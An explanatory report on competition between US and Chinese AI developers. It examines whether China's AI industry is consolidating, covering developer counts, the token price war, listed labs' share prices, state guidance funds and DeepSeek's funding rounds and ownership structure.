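# US and Chinese AI developers: competition, consolidation in China and the global AI race

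## Who is competing, and what does consolidation mean?

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's strongest general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at a given time. In late 2026 the strongest public models are American. Chinese models reach the same level of performance some months later, a delay called the capability lag. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimated the lag at about six and a half months.

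A handful of American companies make the most advanced AI models, and they mostly sell access to them rather than releasing them for download. China has many more developers. Most let anyone download their best models, and some have government funds as investors. Since early 2026, analysts have disagreed about whether the Chinese industry is consolidating and how large a role the state plays in this. Consolidation might help China close the gap faster by concentrating resources in a few developers, but it might also weaken the competition that has driven their progress.

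### How companies make and release a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training means feeding the network examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of development. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the network then processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. It needs less computing power than pre-training but a lot of labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

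People in the industry call computing power "compute" and measure a training run by its number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists Grok 4's training run, by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips and about four years on 10,000.

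Final training runs use only part of an AI developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, which is the running of finished models for users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a company short of chips has to try fewer ideas and serve fewer customers, as well as train smaller models.

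A developer can release a finished model in one of two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and charge for access, through a chat app or an interface that other companies' software can call. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, even if the training data and code stay private. Anyone with enough chips can then run and modify the model. The developer cannot recall it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

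### Distillation, fast following and export controls

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, records the answers (and the reasoning, where the teacher shows it), and trains the student to imitate them. This works even if the teacher's weights are not public, because customers of a paid service can also collect answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation cannot directly carry a model past the frontier, because it needs an existing teacher.

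Fast following is the wider practice of progressing more cheaply by learning from a leader's products, outputs and published methods. Much of the saving probably comes from running fewer experiments. If experiments use most of the research compute, a company that already knows which idea worked can skip many of the failed attempts. Borrowing happens in both directions. Fortune China (2026) reported that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen models to help train its model Muse Spark.

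An export control is a rule that forbids transferring goods, technology or services to foreigners, or requires a licence to do so. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers the Chinese ones. A company can also use chips without importing them, by renting chips in another country over the internet, which lawyers call remote access.

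### The American developers

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five of these developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

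| Developer | What it is | Compute in use, December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Maker of ChatGPT, with around a billion users; rents nearly all its chips | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google | Makes the Gemini models in its laboratory Google DeepMind; owns a very large stock of chips | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Maker of Claude; rents nearly all its chips, from Google and Amazon among others | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
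| Meta | Owner of Facebook; builds its models in Meta Superintelligence Labs and owns a very large stock of chips | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| xAI | Maker of Grok; now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google overlap so much that their order is uncertain. The figures for Google and Meta are also uncertain because both companies divide their chips between their AI laboratories and other uses, and outsiders can only estimate the split. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 (Reuters, *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX and xAI in $1tn mega deal*), and xAI has called itself SpaceXAI since July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

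### The Chinese developers

Three large technology companies fund AI with money from their older businesses. Alibaba, which runs online shops and a cloud computing service, has bet on open-weight models with its Qwen family. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its models mostly closed. Its chatbot Doubao is the most widely used AI app in China and passed 100 million daily users during the Spring Festival of February 2026. Tencent runs WeChat, a messaging app with more than a billion monthly users. In April 2026, Fortune China judged Tencent slightly behind its rivals in AI.

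Specialist labs depend on their models to survive. They have no mature business to cover the cost of chips, a point Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) makes about the first three of the four labs below.

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund and raised its first outside money only in 2026.
- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Its backers include Alibaba and the investment firm HongShan, according to Fortune (2026).
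- Z.ai, also called Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It has sold shares in Hong Kong and still loses several times what it earns.
- MiniMax also trades in Hong Kong. It adapted its newest model, M4, to run on chips from Huawei and Alibaba, as the state-run newspaper Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* reported.

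China Telecom and Huawei stand somewhat apart from both groups. China Telecom is a state-owned telephone carrier with its own AI laboratories. In November 2026 it described how it had pre-trained a model with 285 billion parameters (weights) on 8,192 Huawei chips, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*. Huawei makes telephones and network equipment, has its own family of AI models, and designs the Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

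This list leaves out many companies. Gul also names Baidu, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun and Baichuan, along with two newcomers from other industries, the electronics maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model, released in June 2026, without Nvidia hardware.

Investment also blurs the boundaries between the groups. By mid-2025, Alibaba and Tencent had invested in most of the prominent start-ups, including Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan and Moonshot (Caixin Global, 2025). Whether such a start-up counts as an independent competitor depends on how much say its shareholders have.

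### Four meanings of consolidation

Consolidation can mean that fewer independent competitors remain, or that capital, chips or control are concentrated in a few of them. Discussions of Chinese AI use the word for at least four developments without distinguishing them.

The most familiar meaning of consolidation is a fall in the number of developers, through exit or merger. In February 2026, JPMorgan's Chinese securities arm reported that the number of developers with the skill and capital to compete for the lead had dropped from more than 200 to fewer than ten, according to Exame's *Setor de IA na China caminha para consolidação, diz JPMorgan* (2026). Nine months later, Gul wrote of dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models.

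Part of the difference comes from what each of them counted. Competing for first place is a much stricter test than maintaining a respectable model, and 200 companies probably never had the money to pass it. A looser test gives a far larger number. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian used more than 6,000 records of generative AI models filed with Chinese regulators up to November 2025, including services that only run another company's model. A claim that the number of developers is falling therefore means little without a definition of who qualifies. Mergers also don't always reduce the count. When SpaceX bought xAI, the number of American frontier developers stayed the same because the buyer was a rocket company, not another frontier developer.

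Consolidation can also mean the concentration of state capital, when central or local government funds and state-owned companies put most of their investment into a few chosen firms. These firms can remain separate and keep competing, perhaps harder than before because they have more to spend. The investment may change who can influence them, depending on its terms. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, described state-led funds for AI, including one of $8.2 billion for start-ups, but credited private technology firms with most of the industry's growth. Qian likewise found that private companies drive development.

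Companies also merge their own AI units. On 16 March 2026 Alibaba combined its model laboratory, its Qwen assistant and three other units into one business group, Alibaba Token Hub, led by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (PYMNTS, *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy*, 2026). A reorganisation like this may end duplicated work and give one person control over how the company divides its chips. It does not reduce the number of competitors in the market, and the state need not be involved.

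Finally, consolidation can mean pooling chips or research under central direction. RAND described one of the government's policy tools as a planned National Integrated Computing Network, which would let users draw on the combined chips of state-run and commercial data centres. Developers that shared chips could still compete over models, and a pool might even keep small developers in business if they cannot afford their own chips. Pooling research would go much further, because rival teams would have to share their methods or work on a joint model.

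These developments can move in different directions at the same time, and some already have. Caixin Global (2025) reports that several of the start-ups the Chinese press called "AI Tigers" had stopped competing to build foundation models (large general-purpose models) by the end of 2025. Xiaomi and Meituan entered the competition around that time or soon after. Alibaba's reorganisation did not change the number of companies. If a government fund bought into five struggling labs, it would concentrate state capital in them, but it might also save two or three that would otherwise have closed.

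### Timeline

- **7 October 2022.** The United States restricts China's ability to buy and to manufacture certain high-end chips, under rules set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).
- **January 2025.** DeepSeek releases a model that rivals the best American ones at a reported training cost of $6 million. Nvidia loses almost $600 billion of market value in one day, by the account of 80,000 Hours.
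- **February 2026.** SpaceX buys xAI.
- **16 March 2026.** Alibaba merges its AI units.
- **June to August 2026.** Chinese developers release five notable models in eight weeks, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, by the count in the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026).
- **19 November 2026.** BIS extends its licensing rules to data centres abroad that give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of compute, as explained in Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

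## Is China's AI industry consolidating?

China has lost many AI developers since 2023, but most were small. The leading group still has about ten companies, and new ones have joined it. As of early December 2026, no two leading labs were known to have merged. Forecasts of further consolidation are based largely on a price war that makes it harder for independent labs to recover their costs.

### How many developers are left

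JPMorgan reported in February 2026 that the number of developers had fallen from more than 200 to fewer than ten, but it counted only potential leaders. According to Exame, the bank thought that the "war of the models" had lost force and that the survivors were now competing over everyday applications. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, also describes consolidation as well advanced. It says that more than 100 models were on the exhibition floor a year earlier and that the number has since "fallen dramatically". However, it gives no figure for 2026, and a company can skip a trade fair without leaving the industry.

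In a Bloomberg report that Mint carried in October, the Bank of America analyst Alex Liu said that China had more than ten AI labs and would eventually have fewer, but that it was too early to tell which would drop out. If the two banks used the same definition, the top group grew between February and October. They probably used different definitions, but their figures don't show that the group shrank during 2026.

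Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* mentions roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that dissolved or deregistered within two years, while Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) puts the number of AI firms in China at 5,100. The two figures are almost certainly based on different definitions of an AI company. Most of the 80,000 probably never trained a model, so their closure is weak evidence about competition at the frontier.

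### What happened to six start-ups

The "AI Tigers" were six start-ups that the Chinese press treated in 2023 as candidates to become China's OpenAI. 钛媒体's *无人再议AI六小龙* (roughly, "Nobody discusses the six AI dragons any more") and 虎嗅网's *阶跃星辰* (2026), a profile of StepFun, describe how far the six have since diverged.

| Start-up | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Trains general models; listed in Hong Kong on 8 January |
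| MiniMax | Trains general models; listed in Hong Kong on 9 January |
| Moonshot AI | Trains general models and sells access to them; a funding round in July valued it at $35 billion |
| StepFun | Trains general models, supplies them to phone makers and launched its own phone in October |
| Baichuan | Gave up general models in April 2025 to concentrate on medicine |
| 01.AI | Cut its pre-training team at the end of 2024; sells AI applications to businesses |

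Baichuan and 01.AI left the race but did not close. 01.AI had revenue of 250 million yuan (about $37 million) in 2025 and plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027. Exits like these lower a count like JPMorgan's even though no company goes bankrupt or is taken over. They are also easy to miss, and Gul's list of Chinese model developers still includes Baichuan.

钛媒体 attributes the retreats to the cost of competing with cloud companies. A start-up training general models has to keep up in chips, data and staff at the same time, while its larger rivals already have cash, chips and customers. As models become more similar, the start-up also loses bargaining power with customers.

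### New entrants

While some start-ups were leaving, companies from other industries were coming in. miHoYo (the studio behind the game Genshin Impact), Xiaomi and Meituan are all building language models from scratch. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash doing the same. The three Chinese companies have existing businesses that can pay for training, an advantage that Baichuan and 01.AI lacked.

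At least one of the newcomers is already a serious competitor. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025. Mint reported that by October 2026, Xiaomi's models scored slightly higher than the latest from Z.ai and MiniMax on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence. By the end of June, Meituan's LongCat 2.0 was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models from many companies.

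Gul contrasts three American champions with a changing group of strong Chinese labs, and argues that this breadth protects China because if one or two companies stumble, others keep the country near the frontier. OpenRouter's figures support the idea that the group changes. Within a year of MiMo's release, Xiaomi had nearly a fifth of all traffic there. But in the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, DeepSeek had 24.5% of requests, Z.ai 13.4% and Alibaba's Qwen 5.4%, out of about 48% for all Chinese models, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). That left around 5% for Xiaomi and all other Chinese developers combined.

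The two measurements may count traffic differently, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than a company with a long contract. Even so, three companies took about nine-tenths of Chinese usage in one week, while a company outside those three had been near the top some months earlier. A single week's market shares would therefore make China look more consolidated than it is.

### Why small developers leave while the top stays crowded

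The number of developers can fall from 200 to far fewer while competition grows among the strongest ten, because the two groups face different pressures. In 2023, a small company that wanted a Chinese-language model might have trained one itself. Now it can download a Qwen or DeepSeek model and adapt it, which saves most of the cost. A company that does this stops developing general models but may keep all its customers.

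Investors have been funding continued competition among the leading labs. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion between January and August 2026, according to Huxiu. Z.ai raised about $5 billion in September, and DeepSeek closed a round of nearly $16 billion in October, as The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported. State-backed investors also joined DeepSeek's round. This capital is heavily concentrated in three labs, but it allows each of them to train another generation of models without looking for a buyer.

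Local governments work against consolidation too. Lin counts more than thirty provincial governments that finance their own preferred AI companies, often in competition with neighbouring provinces and sometimes at odds with Beijing's priorities. In its AI plan, Anhui cites regional competition as a reason for its spending. A province that wants a local champion has little reason to let it close or be absorbed by a company from elsewhere. Graylin and colleagues found that regional champions had survived the shake-out.

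### How the price war works

Developers charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. The cost of training a model does not depend on how many tokens it later produces, so any sale priced above the cost of running the model helps to recover it. If a rival offers a similar model for less, a developer may therefore cut its own price and accept a thin margin rather than leave its data centre idle. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported in June that analysts expected price cuts to continue because models were becoming more alike and cheaper to run.

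The price cuts began in May 2024, when ByteDance reduced the price of its Doubao model by 99% and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Chinese commentators call this involution (*neijuan*), competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gains. According to Lin, the 2024 cuts severely weakened mid-sized companies and left fewer competitors. Beijing launched a campaign against involution in 2025, but the cuts continued. In May 2026 Xiaomi lowered some of its prices by up to 99%, and DeepSeek cut prices for its V4-Pro model by 75%.

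Open weights add to the pressure, because a lab that publishes a model may have to compete with cloud companies selling it. In June 2026 Tencent's cloud service cut its prices for DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5%, according to Zhou's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). Global Times reported in *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) that Tencent also halved its price for MiniMax's M3 that month.

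Low prices do not always mean losses. Zhou explains that DeepSeek bases its prices on cost, aiming to recover its equipment spending within ten months. If the equipment lasts about five years, revenue is six times depreciation, which gives a gross margin of about 83% if depreciation is the only cost. The reported margin for the first seven months of 2026 was 82.9%. An industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity alone, which is hard to reconcile with a margin that high.

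Gross margin leaves out research, salaries and the cost of training, so DeepSeek may still lose money overall. But it can probably keep its prices low for a long time. Most other Chinese developers set their prices by comparison with rival models of similar quality. When DeepSeek finds a cheaper way to run a model and passes on the saving, they have to respond even if their own costs haven't fallen. In September, for example, a new design cut DeepSeek's need for one expensive kind of memory by three quarters, and its prices fell too.

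However, the average domestic price of model services rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026 on a comparable basis, according to figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, reported in Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). Developers raised prices early in 2026, before the cuts that began in late spring. They have also introduced larger models, which cost more to run. So the price of a given model can fall quickly while the average model on sale becomes more expensive. Foreign models still cost about 8.7 times as much as domestic ones by the institute's measure.

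### The price war and the two listed labs

The effects of the price war are easiest to follow at Z.ai and MiniMax, because both publish accounts and have a daily share price. Demand for their shares was initially very high. Members of the public applied for 1,159 times the Z.ai shares on offer to them and more than 1,837 times the MiniMax shares, according to *印奇挂帅后，阶跃星辰要做大模型第三股？* (董, 2026).

The two companies earn money differently. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai made about 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, mostly for government bodies and companies with sensitive data. MiniMax made more than 70% from consumer apps, largely outside China. Neither business depends mainly on selling tokens to software developers, the market where price cuts are deepest. But Z.ai was counting on that market for the growth its investors had paid for.

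Z.ai's shares peaked at HK$2,980 on 22 June 2026 and MiniMax's at HK$1,330 in March. 东方财富网's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026) links their later fall to a series of price cuts and a weak Hong Kong market. On 26 August Z.ai launched a model at a tenth of its flagship's price. On 23 September OpenAI permanently halved the prices it charges developers. On 19 October MiniMax released M3.1 Flash, which it said cost 70% less to use than its predecessor. Three days later MiniMax closed below its listing price of HK$165 for the first time, at HK$160.70, and Z.ai closed at HK$460.80. Mint put the two companies' combined loss of value from their highs at $150 billion.

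Rivals' model releases hurt both companies, as do rivals' prices. Shares in both dropped sharply in July when Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in a global coding ranking.

When a lab has to keep raising money, a low share price means its existing shareholders give up more of the company each time. In July MiniMax set out to raise HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) through new shares and convertible bonds (Hsiao, 2026, *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*). Raising that sum from new shares alone would have taken about 12 million shares at the March peak, but about 100 million at October's price.

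The next test comes in January 2027, when lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell for a set period, expire on shares that investors bought before the listings. About 178 million Z.ai shares and 25 million MiniMax shares will become tradable. Z.ai's earlier expiry, in July, covered 25.7 million shares, or 5.76% of the company, and the price rose by 13% that day. Z.ai's January batch is about seven times as large, roughly 40% of its shares as of July. Holders don't have to sell, but some will have large gains even at current prices. DeepSeek and Moonshot may also list in 2027, and would then compete for the same investors.

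None of this means that either company is about to fail. Based on figures in *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), Z.ai's net loss was 6.5 times its revenue in 2025 and about twice its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was more than five times that of a year earlier. Its $5 billion fundraising came after much of the fall in its share price. Investor sentiment can also reverse quickly. MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 47.7% on 4 December, the day after it presented its M4 model, before losing much of the gain, according to *MiniMax Aktie mit Kursexplosion* (2026). Z.ai's shares were up 20% that morning, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026).

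The price war puts more pressure on independent labs than on their larger competitors. Huxiu estimated in August that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together had annual revenue of about $2 billion. Tencent and Alibaba spent around 120 billion yuan (about $18 billion) on AI equipment and buildings in a single quarter. That spending strains them too, and Alibaba announced that it would sell new shares to raise HK$80 billion. But both can draw on profits from their other businesses if token prices keep falling. If the price war forces out a leading developer, it will probably be an independent lab that can no longer raise money.

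### Mergers between labs and inside them

There is no public record of a merger between two leading Chinese labs, or of a government order for any of them to merge. The closest case was 01.AI, which gave up pre-training at the end of 2024 and whose core team moved to Alibaba's model unit. Alibaba gained researchers and had one fewer competitor in pre-training, but 01.AI remained a separate company.

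Counting deals too early can overstate consolidation, as the case of Manus shows. Meta bought Manus, which makes software agents that carry out tasks for users, for $2 billion in December 2025, but in April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered the companies to undo the purchase. In July Graylin and colleagues passed on a report that Tencent was acquiring Manus. By October Manus had instead raised $500 million after its split from Meta, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. Beijing intervened to keep Manus out of foreign hands and did not use the intervention to combine it with a Chinese rival.

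Shared ownership is more common than merger. Deng's *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips* (2026) describes Tencent's stakes in companies ranging from model makers to chip designers. Registration records examined in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) also list Tencent among the investors in DeepSeek's second round, alongside the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom. So far there is little sign that Tencent wants less fierce competition, as an investor with shares in several rivals might, since it develops its own models and has joined in the price cuts.

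Consolidation has gone further inside the large companies. On 20 March 2026, four days after Alibaba merged its AI units, Tencent told its staff that it was closing the AI Lab it had set up in 2016. Some of the lab's researchers moved to the Hunyuan model team under Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). Semafor reported that ByteDance has also announced a merger of the product teams for its chatbot and its business software.

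### The state-owned consortium

In February 2026 a group of enterprises owned by China's central government, guided by the commission that supervises them, formed a consortium for embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The consortium does not combine the labs that make language models. Its members also include private companies, universities and research institutes. Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026) lists its priorities as applications, datasets, core technologies, industry coordination and links with finance.

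The same commission runs an online platform, the Huanxin Community, that is closer to a shared pool of resources. It opened in July 2025, offers free public use of 2,200 Chinese AI chips and has collected more than 4,700 models. That may help a university group or a small company. But China Telecom used almost four times as many chips to pre-train a single model, so the pool is too small to replace a leading lab's own supply of chips.

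Officials do want state-owned companies to take a larger part in organising the industry. In January the commission's vice-chairman, Pang Xiaogang, presented them as organisers of what *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026) calls a "more coherent industrial layout". Pang was speaking about applying AI across the economy, which could give state-owned companies considerable influence as customers but is very different from a plan to merge their suppliers.

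### Cloud services and chips

Concentration may be greater in cloud computing than in models. A cloud provider needs large data centres before it can serve its first big customer, whereas a model developer can rent them. DoNews' *大模型* describes SiliconFlow as the only start-up among the four largest providers of AI models through public clouds in China. This is thin evidence because it doesn't include market shares, but it fits with the spending by Alibaba and Tencent. It suggests that many model developers may depend on a few companies to reach customers.

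China has several AI chip designers, some of them newly listed. Biren went public in Hong Kong six days before Z.ai. Chip prices have risen while model prices have fallen. Huawei's quoted price for its Ascend 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, and Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also raised their prices, according to Reuters reporting summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Bubble 'Bursting' in China's Stock Market* (2026). A worldwide memory shortage explains much of the increase, so higher prices don't prove that a few suppliers control the market. One Shanghai fund manager expects chipmakers to end up in a price war too. For now, independent labs pay more for each new chip and earn less for each token it produces.

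## Who finances Chinese AI, and what control does the state gain?

Private investors and technology companies still supply most of the known funding for China's leading independent labs, but the state's share grew quickly in 2026. State investors provided about 2% of DeepSeek's first outside funding round in June and 27% of its second in October. They own only around 5% of the company, and most of them have no vote. Beijing has much more power over the labs as a regulator than as an investor. It can undo a sale to a foreign buyer, keep out foreign investors and delay a stock market listing.

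### The channels of state support

Much of the state's money passes through government guidance funds, which buy stakes in companies in industries the government wants to promote. Wang says backers committed 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) to these funds over two decades. Backers have promised this money, but the funds may not have collected or invested it yet. The table uses figures from Wang, from reports on DeepSeek's funding, and from the Reuters report *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall*, published by Business Standard.

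| Fund | Announced size | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), three phases | 687 billion yuan | Stakes in chipmakers such as SMIC and YMTC and in their suppliers |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund, January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan in each of DeepSeek's two rounds; reportedly a stake in Moonshot |
| National venture capital guidance fund, 2025 | 100 billion yuan | More than 25 deals in AI, chips, biotechnology and other fields |
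| Shanghai Future Industries Fund | About 15 billion yuan | 5.3 billion yuan approved by the end of April 2026 |

Adding up the second column would count some money twice, because the national AI fund's 60 billion yuan came from the third phase of the Big Fund, as the law professor Angela Zhang explains in The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*. The announced sizes are also a poor guide to how much the funds have spent. The AI fund's two investments in DeepSeek amount to about 3% of its capital. Shanghai's fund had approved roughly a third of its money, some of which may still be unpaid.

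National fund managers rarely choose companies themselves. According to Wang, they often delegate the choice to regional governments or private venture capital firms. Some local investors are very large. By August 2026, Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, the city's main state investor, managed 41 funds worth more than 300 billion yuan, five times the announced size of the national AI fund.

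State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Wang found that foreign investors' share of Chinese venture deals, by value, fell from 54.8% in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. However, Chen's figure covers money promised to investment funds across many industries. The leading AI labs also raise money directly from companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and Meituan, so the state's share of their capital is much smaller.

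The state also supports AI companies without taking shares in them. The journal American Affairs lists data centres, procurement mandates and compute vouchers, which are credits for renting chips, among the ways the Chinese state promotes AI. Government bodies also buy AI products, and *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) puts these purchases at $5.6 billion a year across all applications. The state may have more influence over a company like Z.ai, which installs models for government bodies, as a customer than it would as a small shareholder.

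### DeepSeek's first outside round

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, refused outside money for years. The company's first outside round, in June 2026, raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang kept control of the company, according to the newsletter CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* and The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which summarises reporting by The Information.

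1. In April, before outsiders invested, Liang increased DeepSeek's registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan and subscribed all of the increase himself. His direct stake rose from 1% to 34%. A partnership he controls held the other 66%.
2. Liang committed 20 billion yuan to the June round, about two-fifths of the total.
3. Tencent contributed 10 billion yuan, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital about 3 billion each. They paid into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and the partnership bought the DeepSeek shares. In a limited partnership, the general partner makes the decisions, while the limited partners supply money and share the gains. So Tencent and the others have a claim on part of DeepSeek's value but no vote.
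4. These investors agreed to a five-year lock-up. It ends early if DeepSeek lists on a stock exchange, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).
5. The National AI Industry Investment Fund put about 1 billion yuan directly into DeepSeek. It received voting rights and has no lock-up.

The fund is the only outside investor with a vote, but its stake is small. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* puts the fund's investment at about $150 million. At a valuation above $50 billion, that is less than 0.3% of the company. Liang can outvote the fund on everything unless it also negotiated a veto, which the June reports do not mention. The fund's other privileges may matter more than its vote. It can sell its shares when it likes, and a direct shareholder usually has a better right to see a company's records than someone who invests through a partnership.

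CIW attributes the round to a need to keep staff, several of whom had left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent. Once outside investors have put a price on a company, it can offer its researchers share options with a known value. If keeping staff was the main reason for the round, Liang was free to turn away any investor who disliked the terms, which would explain why Tencent accepted so little in return for 10 billion yuan.

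Press reports have confused two state funds by calling both the "Big Fund". In May, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) named the chip fund, which usually goes by that nickname, as the lead investor in DeepSeek's funding round. After the round closed, The Information and other outlets identified the state investor as the National AI Industry Investment Fund. The later reports are more reliable because they describe the completed deal and give the fund's terms. They also show that the state did not lead the round, since Liang invested about twenty times as much as the AI fund. Zhang's account of where the AI fund got its capital probably explains the confusion, since chip-fund money did reach DeepSeek, but only through the AI fund.

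### The second round and who owns DeepSeek now

DeepSeek began raising money again within months. Its target rose from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
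| Valuation | More than $50 billion | About $92 billion |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| National AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| All state investors | 2% | 27% |

The national AI fund invested the same amount both times, so the jump in the state's share came from state-owned companies. 凤凰网, summarising a report in The Information, names the carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and the investment banks CICC and Citic Securities. Each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. Some had commercial reasons to invest. For example, DeepSeek had reportedly hired Citic Securities in September to prepare a stock market listing. The state's 27% share therefore reflects both government policy and ordinary business, and outsiders can't tell how much of it Beijing asked for.

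The state's share of the round is also much larger than its share of the company. The partnership for the second round holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to registration records examined by Yicai Global. If state investors supplied 27% of the money in that round, it gave them a little under 5% of the company, or around 5% with the AI fund's first investment. Graylin and colleagues were already calling DeepSeek "partially state-owned" in August, which was accurate but easy to misread. The shares that Liang and his original partnership held before June should still amount to about three-quarters of DeepSeek, provided none have changed hands.

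世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that most outside investors in DeepSeek again have no vote, though the national fund is an exception. A company that Liang owns 99% of manages the partnership. Investors had almost no room to negotiate and received limited information. Some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the structure.

In a typical government venture fund, as Beraja and colleagues describe it, state-owned companies contribute as limited partners, while a government agency is the general partner, chooses the investments and keeps a veto. At DeepSeek, state-owned companies are also limited partners, but the founder is in charge.

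By 20 November the company register had recorded the second round. 世界新聞網 reports that DeepSeek plans to start the listing process before year-end, and The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* gives early 2027 as the target for the listing.

The Information's sources say the fundraising target was larger partly because of the price of chips. During the four months of fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. If DeepSeek spent the whole round on these servers, it would get about 44,000 chips, compared with about 56,000 at the earlier price. DeepSeek also wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended.

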